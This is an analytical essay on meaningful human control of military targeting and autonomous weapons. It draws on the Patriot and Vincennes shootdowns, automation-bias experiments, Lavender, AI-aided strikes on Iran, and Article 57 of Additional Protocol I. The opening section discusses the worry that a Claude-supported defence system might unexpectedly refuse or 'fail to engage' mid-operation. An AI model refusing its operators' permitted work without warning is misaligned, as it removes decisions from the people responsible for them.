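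In March, a federal court in California declined to rule on who should decide what the AI is safe to do. It noted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the department could simply stop using Claude and find another supplier. In August, the same court struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

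The majority in the Washington case found that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through the way it trained Claude, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The department could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. For the majority, it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

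Anthropic wanted to exclude a whole category of use, much as a manufacturer might refuse to certify an aircraft for flight in storms. It did not ask to approve targets or watch missions, so its restriction was not control over attacks in the sense that most of the debate uses. If a military knows about such a limit beforehand, it can plan around it or buy something else. A model that unexpectedly refused in the middle of an operation would be a problem, because it would take a decision away from the commander without giving it to anybody who understood the situation. The majority's worry is strongest for that case, and weaker for a written restriction that both sides had discussed for months.

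In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision, arguing that it exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

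## Do the people who approve or supervise attacks really decide?

Approving or supervising attacks gives a person control only if that person would stop a wrong one. An approval rate alone doesn't reveal whether they would. An officer who approves 98 per cent of the targets that software proposes may be carefully checking a very good program, or may be pressing a button whenever a light comes on, like the operator in Article 36's example. The difference appears only when the machine is wrong, so the useful evidence is about what people do then. Some comes from government investigations of accidents, and some from experiments. Much less is public about the software that has proposed targets in recent wars.

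### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that none of those missiles did any damage.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply,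 most likely because of a power failure that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to fire early and to trust the system, and the training covered generic threats more than false alarms. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

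A Patriot missile destroyed the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, over central Iraq on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also identified the jet as a missile. Because they agreed, all three became "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, and the command centre ordered a launch.

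John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's internal work on operator vigilance after the accidents, gives a different account of the final events in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Commanders wanted a second look before any further shots, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to radar interference, an officer at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The officer only meant to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18 instead.

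If Hawley is right, a human gave the order that caused the launch without deciding to launch a missile. The standby arrangement was supposed to add a human decision, but it failed because the officer did not know or had forgotten what the order would do in that mode. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer could still have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight. According to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on Central Command's inquiry, soldiers had also violated standard launch procedures, but Central Command punished nobody.

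### Trust and training

The Defense Science Board blamed part of the problem on Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol and on the Army's training of operators to trust the software. This approach makes sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were only nine missile engagements in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

Those figures give very different error rates for Patriot depending on whether errors are counted per sortie or per engagement. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But the batteries engaged only eleven targets, and two of them were friendly aircraft. When a crew was about to fire at something the system had classified as a missile, the chance that it was a friendly aircraft was roughly one in five. A crew that thought the system was hardly ever wrong would have badly underestimated that risk.

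The crews' skills had also declined. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills needed to keep track of all aircraft had atrophied because twelve years of training had focused on ballistic missiles. Hawley adds that Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War made the Army complacent, and that it then reduced training time and used less experienced crews. In 1992, he had warned against relying on the automatic mode.

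Hawley mainly argues that supervising an automatic weapon is harder than operating a manual one. The supervisor has less to do from minute to minute but more to monitor, and must understand the software well enough to notice when it is wrong. One general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he is no longer sure what training would be adequate.

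The Defense Science Board nevertheless recommended more human control, through a protocol that let operators oversee and control the system's major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still happened in tests of software upgrades, particularly when a test departed from its script. He doesn't oppose automatic modes, and he warns that supervisors who trust a system too little could be overwhelmed in a large missile attack. He wants crews to practise on difficult cases for long enough to know when to trust the system.

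The British inquiry also found many causes other than the crew's one-minute decision. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, but the inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second method of identifying friendly aircraft. The people who planned the return routes had not allowed for the location and range of the Patriot batteries.

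Correcting several of these faults might have saved the Tornado before its symbol appeared on the display, which supports the case for controlling the whole targeting process. But the inquiry also thought a short delay would probably have saved it. A crew with different training could have made a real decision in that minute, so the accident doesn't show that a human at the end of the process is useless.

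In a more recent case, people responded slowly to a clear warning of a mistake, whatever part automation had played in causing it. In December 2024 a US carrier group in the Red Sea shot down one of its own jets after somebody identified it as an anti-ship missile. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the group's legal adviser noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile's track, and that a voice then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Over the next few minutes, word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but nobody gave orders.

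### The Vincennes

People can also make mistakes when their instruments are accurate. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In a review included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed and collected accurate data. But crew members reported that the airliner was descending towards them when it was in fact climbing.

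The crew had already labelled the airliner a fighter. It had taken off from an airfield that the Iranian military also used, and a crew member picked up an identification code associated with Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from another aircraft, because the equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it moved and the operator may still have been querying the area around the airfield. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room challenged the label.

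The captain had less than five minutes to decide, during a gun battle with Iranian boats. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. Three other crew members supported the report, but Crowe thought it unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that the crew also misread the airliner's speed. The crew of at least one other American ship nearby interpreted the same information correctly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*.

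Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. But Crowe wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The crew misread accurate measurements rather than overruling a correct identification, so the case can't show that an automatic weapon would have spared the airliner.

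Crowe doubted that the mistakes changed the outcome. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have counted as unidentified and presumably hostile, and it was approaching the ship without answering warnings. But Crowe was defending his own service, and a correct report that the aircraft was climbing might have made the captain hesitate. If Crowe was right, the rules, the recent history of attacks and the lack of time had largely determined the captain's decision before he made it. Crowe's suggestions included redesigning the display to show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

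### Experiments with wrong advice

Accidents show how people fail but not how often. Experiments can measure how often people fail because researchers know when the advice is wrong. Most research on automation bias concerns fields such as medicine and aviation, and little of it covers military tasks.

The largest military experiment, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), asked 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten pictures in which part of the aircraft was hidden or hard to see, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied who gave the advice, whether they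 described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers after 23 per cent of recommendations, more often in the harder rounds and less often if they had done well in practice. The estimated probability of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

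Changing an answer is sensible, though, when the advice is right or the first answer was a guess. Horowitz and Kahn's main results are therefore better evidence of how much advice influences people than of how often it misleads them.

Kahn and colleagues measured errors more directly in 2025, when they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a visible guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was about 8 per cent for a cadet and 18 per cent for a member of the public.

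The cadets also paid attention to evidence of reliability, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made hardly any difference. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education explains the cadets' better results, but they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the public did and were much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. The gap in results between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores.

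They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful because the advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so people would have had to reject correct advice almost every time. The count seems to include trials in which people had already given the right answer themselves and kept it.

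Independent judgement was probably easier in these experiments than it would be for an officer reviewing targets. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and they could check the advice against the picture. An officer who opens a file already labelled "enemy commander" has neither advantage. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and no military would knowingly use software that bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate, because they stop checking. But officers who approve real attacks may have more than ten seconds, more training than a cadet, and colleagues to consult.

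The test also misses people who were wrong from the start and then received advice that confirmed their mistake, because it records only those who changed their answer after wrong advice. Confirmation of this kind misled the crews who shot down the F/A-18.

Research outside the military also gives reason for caution. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which humans working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. When the AI was better than the human, adding the human tended to make the result worse than the AI's alone. This undermines the assumption that adding a person to good software always makes it safer, although it doesn't mean that the pairs did worse than humans alone, and accuracy isn't the only reason to want a human decision about killing.

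### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known claims about hurried approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call reported on a program called Lavender. Six unnamed intelligence officers told them that it scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender proposed as a target, mostly to check that the person was a man, although they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The magazine had earlier reported on the Gospel, a program that proposed buildings as targets.

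The Israeli army denied this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the reported figure of 20 seconds per decision is probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. They make this point in a footnote and did not investigate it themselves. The figure remains unconfirmed because the accounts conflict, the officers are anonymous, and the army has an interest in denying it.

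If the officers' account is right, people approved attacks without examining them, but if Kahn and colleagues are right, the important decision was how much confidence to require, which commanders made for many targets at once. That decision works like the threshold in the radar hunter's software. A careful analyst might reject some of the proposed targets, but someone else's choice would still have determined which ones were on the list.

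### The strikes on Iran

American forces used AI to help find targets in the 2026 war with Iran, and the military has confirmed that it used AI tools there. The main system reporters have described, the Maven Smart System, combines data from many sensors and helps staff identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using Maven before the war needed only about twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

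Most of the details about Iran come from the press. Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. It also describes a mistaken American strike on a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled a military site. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions".

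That assurance doesn't settle how much people decided, because it doesn't specify which decisions count as critical, what the humans saw, or how often they refused. It's also hard to judge from the pace of the strikes how much attention each target got without knowing how many people reviewed them. A thousand attacks in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If one commander had to approve them all, that commander could spend at most 86 seconds on each, on average. Twenty reviewers dividing the attacks among them and working around the clock could spend nearly half an hour on each.

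The school strike is consistent with more than one view of human control. If the report about outdated data is correct, the error began when staff failed to update the intelligence, a task that is part of vetting in NATO's process. An approver with a recent picture of the site might still have seen that it was a school, but one with only the old label would have had no reason to refuse. The report doesn't establish that AI selected the school, and a human analyst working from the same data could have made the same mistake.

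### The arithmetic of approval

An illustrative calculation shows how little a hurried approval can achieve. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each finishes in five hours and 33 minutes. If the reviewer notices a fifth of the errors and approves all 900 correct targets, 80 wrong targets remain on the list. About 8 per cent of the approved targets are then wrong, compared with 10 per cent without a review. These numbers resemble those in the reports about Lavender, except that the proportion of errors the reviewer notices is invented.

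The number of wrong targets approved is the number of proposals, times the share that are wrong, times the share of errors that the reviewer misses. Here that is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 80. Changing any of the three factors changes the result:

| Arrangement | Total review time | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds each, a fifth of errors noticed | 5.6 hours | 80 |
| 10 minutes each, four-fifths noticed | 167 hours | 20 |
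| 20 seconds each, a fifth noticed, but only 50 proposals wrong | 5.6 hours | 40 |
| A second, independent reviewer who also takes 20 seconds and notices a fifth | 11 hours | 64 |

People who want approval of each attack can say that the 80 wrong targets result from bad approval. They would not count 20 seconds with a file as an informed decision, and they would want more time, better information and a limit on the number of proposed targets. Ten minutes for each target would take one person about 21 eight-hour shifts, so a military would have to employ more reviewers or attack fewer targets. With only 100 proposals, 10 of them wrong, the original reviewer could spend 200 seconds on each in the same five and a half hours. If the extra time let the reviewer notice half the errors, five wrong targets would get through. This limit would also give up most of the speed that made the software attractive,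 but defenders of approval think this speed needs limiting.

They can add that the calculation counts only mistaken identities. A good approver might still have to refuse many of the 900 "correct" proposals because attacking at that moment would break the rule of proportionality, so the calculation underestimates what the approver adds.

People who want control over the whole process reply that earlier choices had mostly settled the outcome before the reviewer opened the first file. People had already chosen software and a threshold that made one proposal in ten wrong, and had decided what information the file would contain and how many proposals to send through. In the calculation, halving the software's errors saves 40 targets from wrongful attack without adding any review time, while the hurried reviewer saves 20. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, makes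 the related argument that the lethal decision is moving from the weapon into the software that coordinates drones and assigns their targets, and that US rules on autonomous weapons should cover this software.

But the calculation gives no reason to choose between better software and better review. Because the factors multiply, a military that halved the errors and also had a reviewer who noticed four-fifths of the remaining ones would approve only 10 wrong targets. Review also matters because the people upstream cannot correct errors they don't know about. If nobody examines individual proposals carefully, the military may never learn that one in ten is wrong.

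Distributing control among several people adds little protection if they all make the same mistakes. The figure of 64 is correct only if the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. If both read the same file, the second will tend to miss whatever the first missed, and the total could stay close to 80 however many people sign. In the F/A-18 case, two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake, and each took the others' agreement as evidence that it was right.

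### What would settle the dispute

The two camps make different predictions, and militaries could test them. Researchers could give working targeting officers a realistic stream of proposals, secretly include some known to be wrong, and vary the review time, the number of targets per day and the information in the files. If officers with ten minutes and their own access to recent imagery found most of the errors, defenders of approval would be right that it can be fixed. If extra time hardly helped, the problem would have another cause, perhaps how the software presents its proposals or a habit of deferring to it.

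Such an experiment should test the effect of more time separately from the effect of more information. If officers improved only when they could consult a source that the software had not used, an approval rule would work only if planners and designers supplied that source. They would then control much of what the approver could decide. The officers should also review some targets before they see the software's conclusion. Participants in the aircraft experiments always gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and nobody knows how much that helped them resist wrong advice.

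Supervision needs a different test, because supervisors must stay alert for rare events. Patriot crews could spend many uneventful hours in a simulator and then, without warning, face a false track that looks like a missile. If long training on difficult cases enabled most crews to stop the attack in time, Hawley's pessimism about human supervisors would be too strong. If experienced crews still usually failed to stop it, a human veto would add little even when the other conditions for supervision were met, and safety would have to depend on tighter classification criteria and limits on when crews may use the automatic mode.

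Wartime records could answer some of these questions sooner. For Gaza and Iran, the most useful records would cover how many proposals reviewers rejected and why, how long they took, and how many approved targets turned out to be wrong. Investigators could then find the earliest point at which somebody had enough information to prevent each wrong strike. If that person was usually the approver, better approval would prevent most of the mistakes, but if the information had usually been lost before the file reached the approver, it would make more sense to work on intelligence, software and planning.

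## Can decisions made in advance cover the attack that follows?

Even when staff do all their work properly, the situation at the target can change before the weapon strikes. Suppose they photograph a radar site at noon, find no civilians near it and launch the radar hunter, which strikes at five. By then a bus may have parked beside the radar. People who want control over the whole targeting process think the decision at noon can cover the strike at five if the planners allowed for such changes. Their opponents reply that nobody decided on the strike that took place.

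### What Article 57 requires

Both sides can appeal to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which sets out the precautions attackers must take. Four of its rules matter here.

1. In all military operations, the parties must take constant care to spare civilians.
2. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and must not launch the attack if they should expect excessive harm.
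3. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.
4. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one where they expect the least danger to civilians.

Quéguiner (2006), a legal adviser at the Red Cross, interprets these rules strictly in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*. He thinks the duty of constant care creates obligations of its own, because it covers troop movements and manoeuvres as well as attacks. In his view, attackers don't have to be right about a target, but they must use the most effective means reasonably available to check it, and check further if they are in doubt. They also need information about the target's surroundings, and must update what they know if time passes between the decision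 and the attack. The Swedish organisation Diakonia likewise holds that the parties can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground.

The rule about choosing between targets is hard to apply to a weapon that finds its own targets. If three radars would serve the commander equally well, a human with pictures of all three would have to choose the one where a strike would endanger civilians least. The radar hunter dives on the first signal that matches, so planners can only apply the rule beforehand, by excluding sites where a strike would endanger civilians more from the search area.

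### Who must be able to cancel the attack?

The duty to verify falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, but the treaty doesn't specify who must cancel one, or to whom the problem must become apparent. Suppose a scout near the radar sees the bus arrive and radios headquarters, which has no link to the aircraft. The army now knows the strike may be unlawful but can't stop it.

On a strict reading, humans must be able to notice such a change and stop the attack as long as the weapon is in the air. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes a Red Cross position that supports this reading. Under that position, any AI used in an attack must enable combatants to make the legal judgements about that attack. The best argument for the strict reading is that an army could otherwise escape the duty to cancel by choosing weapons that nobody can recall.

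On a more permissive reading, anyone who learns that an attack is unlawful and can stop it must do so, but the treaty doesn't require that someone always be able to stop it. An artillery crew can't call back a shell, and few people think this makes artillery unlawful. The humans must therefore complete their legal assessment by the time they can no longer influence the attack's effects, as Roorda argues, and allow for what might change afterwards.

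Jensen goes further, arguing that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it, and that weapons may one day do it as well as people or better. On this view, an aircraft would satisfy the duty to cancel if its camera detected the bus and its software broke off the dive. But judging whether the harm would be excessive is harder than detecting a bus, because it depends on what destroying the radar is worth at the time. A designer could avoid the need for that judgment by making the aircraft break off whenever it detects any vehicle nearby. It would then miss some lawful targets, which seems acceptable.

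The permissive reading fits the wording of the duty to cancel better. But the radar hunter's users must still meet the duty to choose means that minimise harm. If they could send an aircraft with a working link, or wait until the jamming stops, sending one that nobody can recall may breach that duty. According to the ICRC, what is feasible depends partly on the available alternatives, the risk to the attacker's own forces and the need to save some weapons for other targets. A commander who needs the only recallable aircraft near a city might therefore be justified in sending one that can't be recalled over a desert.

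The starting point of the attack also matters, and it is part of the dispute over what counts as one attack. If the attack begins at launch, the staff must update their information until then. If it begins with the dive, they would have to keep updating their information during the flight, and without a link to the weapon they couldn't act on it.

### How quickly the information goes out of date

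An illustrative calculation shows the effect of time. Suppose the staff see no protected people in the area where the explosion could kill. Protected vehicles, such as buses and ambulances, then enter that area at random, on average one every ten hours.

Let T be the number of hours between the last look and the strike, and divide it into n short intervals. The chance that no vehicle enters during one interval is about 1 − 0.1T/n, so the chance that none enters before the strike is about (1 − 0.1T/n)^n, which approaches e^(−0.1T) as the intervals get shorter. The chance that at least one vehicle enters is therefore 1 − e^(−0.1T), or about 5 per cent for half an hour and 45 per cent for six hours.

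The result depends heavily on the place:

| Protected vehicles entering per hour | Chance of at least one in six hours | Time until the chance reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6% | 5 hours 8 minutes |
| 0.1 | 45% | 31 minutes |
| 1 | 99.8% | 3 minutes |

A live supervisor reduces the risk by making T very short. If the supervisor sees a clear picture at the start of a 30-second dive, the chance that a protected vehicle enters before impact is less than 0.1 per cent at the middle rate. To keep the risk that low over six hours without a link, the commander would need a site that a protected vehicle entered only once in 300 days.

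The formula overstates the danger if vehicles leave before the strike. If each stays for exactly 15 minutes, only those that arrived in the last 15 minutes are still there. The chance of hitting at least one is then about 2.5 per cent, whether the flight lasts one hour or six. But if they stay all day, as a displaced family camping beside the radar might, the full 45 per cent applies. Long flights are therefore most dangerous where changes on the ground tend to last.

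### Limits in place of live control

Planners can't watch the site during the flight, but they can lower the risk, most simply by shortening the flight. They can also use a smaller warhead. If traffic is evenly spread, so that the rate is proportional to the danger area, a warhead that endangers a quarter of the area reduces the six-hour chance from 45 to 14 per cent. Closing the road to the site would reduce it further.

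Limiting the search area helps partly because it saves time. Suppose the aircraft may attack any of ten sites, and one team needs 20 minutes to examine each. When the team finishes the tenth site, its information about the first is three hours old, and there is a 26 per cent chance that a protected vehicle has entered that site before the aircraft takes off. If there were only one site, the team could launch the aircraft as soon as it had examined it.

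Limiting a weapon to certain types of target mainly prevents mistaken identity. It doesn't show who is near a correctly identified radar, unless that type of radar is found only in empty areas, as is usually the case with naval radars far out at sea.

These limits make surprises rarer, but they don't let anyone respond to one. How much risk the rule of proportionality allows depends on the case. A 5 per cent chance of killing forty people on a bus might be excessive if the target is a minor radar, but acceptable if the radar protects a missile battery about to fire on a city.

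Designers could also make the permission to attack expire. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reports that the 2012 American directive on autonomous weapons called for something related. In some circumstances, a weapon was to seek further operator input before continuing, or end the engagement. A radar hunter with an expiring permission might be allowed to attack for 31 minutes over the site in the example. If it could not obtain fresh confirmation by then, it would fly home.

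### Is the wider loop a loophole?

The Dutch advisory bodies counted planning before activation as part of human control, and called this broader form of control the wider loop. PAX (2015), a Dutch peace organisation that helped found the campaign against killer robots, called this loop a loophole. It argued that the Dutch bodies had placed control so early that none remained over selecting and attacking targets. It also argued that they had defined the problem away by counting all existing weapons as controlled and doubting that any state would want the very advanced weapons that might not be controlled.

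The Dutch bodies had also written that for at least ten years humans would have to make the judgements about distinction, proportionality and precautions. PAX took this as a reason to require human control over selecting and attacking targets. The planners could answer that they do make these judgements, only earlier. But PAX also holds that a human must decide on life and death even if a machine could obey the law perfectly, so neither that answer nor a shorter flight would satisfy it.

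In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that planning may be enough in some cases where staff know in advance that a target exists and can map it with reasonable certainty. They argue that it helps much less with targets that appear during the mission. The state still owes civilians a duty of care after launch, but its personnel can no longer influence what the weapon does. An enemy may drive a mobile radar from an empty field to a place beside a school or hospital. The calculation above leaves out such movement because it assumes that the danger area stays where it is and that people enter it at random.

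They also use a definition of control by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Commanders control an outcome if they can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without the order. Suppose the commander wants the weapon to destroy the radar without harming civilians. The order at noon achieves this if the site is still empty at five o'clock. The commander therefore needs to be confident that nothing relevant will change before the attack. In the example, that would be reasonable for a delay of half an hour but not six hours. The criticism is therefore strong against long searches in places where conditions change, but much weaker against a short flight to a quiet place.

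### Wood's defence of weapons without live oversight

Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that humans can meaningfully control a weapon even if nobody can intervene after launch. He borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks meaningful control requires humans in the policy loop but not in the firing loop.

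His main example is an anti-tank weapon that senses radar reflections, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machines, so a competent user would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving. The user could require several sensors to detect a tank before an attack, and switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration. The user could also load a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must never attack. Each of these choices rules out some mistakes.

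If the weapon still hits a bulldozer, Wood thinks the user was in control and took a known risk. He compares this to a soldier throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier knows that civilians might be inside, but nobody would say that the soldier had no control over the grenade.

Wood also distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from those to which people hand over their will. A weapon that applies carefully chosen limits can extend a person's will. People can hand over their will to software that recommends targets, even if a human approves every strike, because they may simply defer to it. This distinction is a good reason to doubt that later decisions are always better. A planner with a day to study one site may exercise more judgement than an officer with 20 seconds to approve a target.

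But Wood's idea of control is inconsistent. He writes that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it criminally. Elsewhere he says that competence is essential and that users must be able to reasonably foresee the outcomes, but the blind shooter can't foresee where the bullets will land. If the shooter still has meaningful control, that control does little to show that an attack is acceptable. If not, a commander with six-hour-old information may lack it too.

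Wood says he isn't necessarily arguing in favour of autonomous weapons. He excludes those that keep learning in the field, calls for narrow limits on area and time, and assumes that users are trying to obey the law. With those conditions, he and his critics disagree less about a weapon's half-hour flight over a desert than their general statements suggest.

### Mines, artillery and cruise missiles

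Wood argues that if control had to continue until impact, it would be inherently wrong to plant anti-tank mines, launch fire-and-forget missiles or fire long-range artillery. He thinks these acts are clearly not inherently wrong, but that they require more extensive precautions as the distance and time between release and impact increase. One could say the same of launching a cruise missile that nobody can redirect in flight.

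These weapons differ in how much a human has decided in advance. The times below are illustrative, and the last column uses the same rate of 0.1 protected vehicles per hour.

| Weapon | What humans have chosen | Time until the strike | Chance that a protected vehicle has entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | A particular place | 1 minute | 0.2% |
| Cruise missile | A particular building | 1 hour | 10% |
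| Radar hunter | A type of target, an area and a time limit | 6 hours | 45% |
| Anti-tank mine | A place and a trigger, such as weight | 30 days | Almost 100% |

Somebody chooses what a shell or cruise missile will hit before it is fired, and only the surroundings can change after that. These examples show that a weapon can be acceptable even if nobody can recall it, but not that choosing a type of target is as good as choosing a specific one.

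The mine is a closer comparison, because its victim also sets it off by fitting a description. A heavy bus may set off a mine meant for a tank, even weeks after the tanks have gone. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, largely because they go on killing and maiming civilians long after the fighting ends. The radar hunter is safer in this respect because its mission ends after six hours, which is an argument for strict time limits.

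### Combining planning with live control

In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Jonathan Kwik tried to turn the competing proposals into a procedure for commanders. He collected statements about human control from 2013 to 2021, looked for what they had in common, and arranged the results in the order the person deploying the weapon would need them.

1. Awareness comes first. The user learns how the weapon works, what the surroundings are like and how the two will affect each other, including what the enemy may do to interfere.
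2. The user decides whether to use this weapon at all. Kwik considers this the most powerful form of control.
3. The user restricts the targets, area, time or munitions, changes the surroundings by closing them to civilian traffic, or keeps a live link.
4. The user's knowledge and these restrictions together make it possible to predict the effects.
5. Accountability follows from the earlier steps.

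After the attack, the user assesses the results and applies the lessons to the next decision.

Kwik notes that tighter restrictions can compensate for poor awareness. In the earlier example, a commander who doesn't know whether 0.1 or 1 protected vehicle enters per hour should plan for the higher rate. To keep the chance at 5 per cent, the commander would have to cut the flight from 31 minutes to 3. If 3 minutes is too short to find the radar, the commander should choose another weapon.

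The framework is useful as a checklist, but it doesn't settle the main dispute, which is whether a live link is required. The link was the only element that some of Kwik's sources rejected as a strict requirement, while others insisted on it. He included it but warned that opinions differ.

Amoroso and Tamburrini do take a position on live control. In their scheme, which adapts Noel Sharkey's five levels, the required level depends on what the weapon will attack and why, where it will operate, and how it works. By default, a human must either select the target or choose it from several that a program suggests. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses:

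- If planners have already chosen the target, an operator may simply approve the attack after confirming that nothing relevant has changed.
- Approval may also be enough for attacks on people or occupied targets in places without civilians, such as some deserts and parts of the high seas. Somebody can then check whether the people are surrendering or wounded.
- Supervision with a veto may be enough for purely defensive weapons that attack objects, such as Iron Dome.

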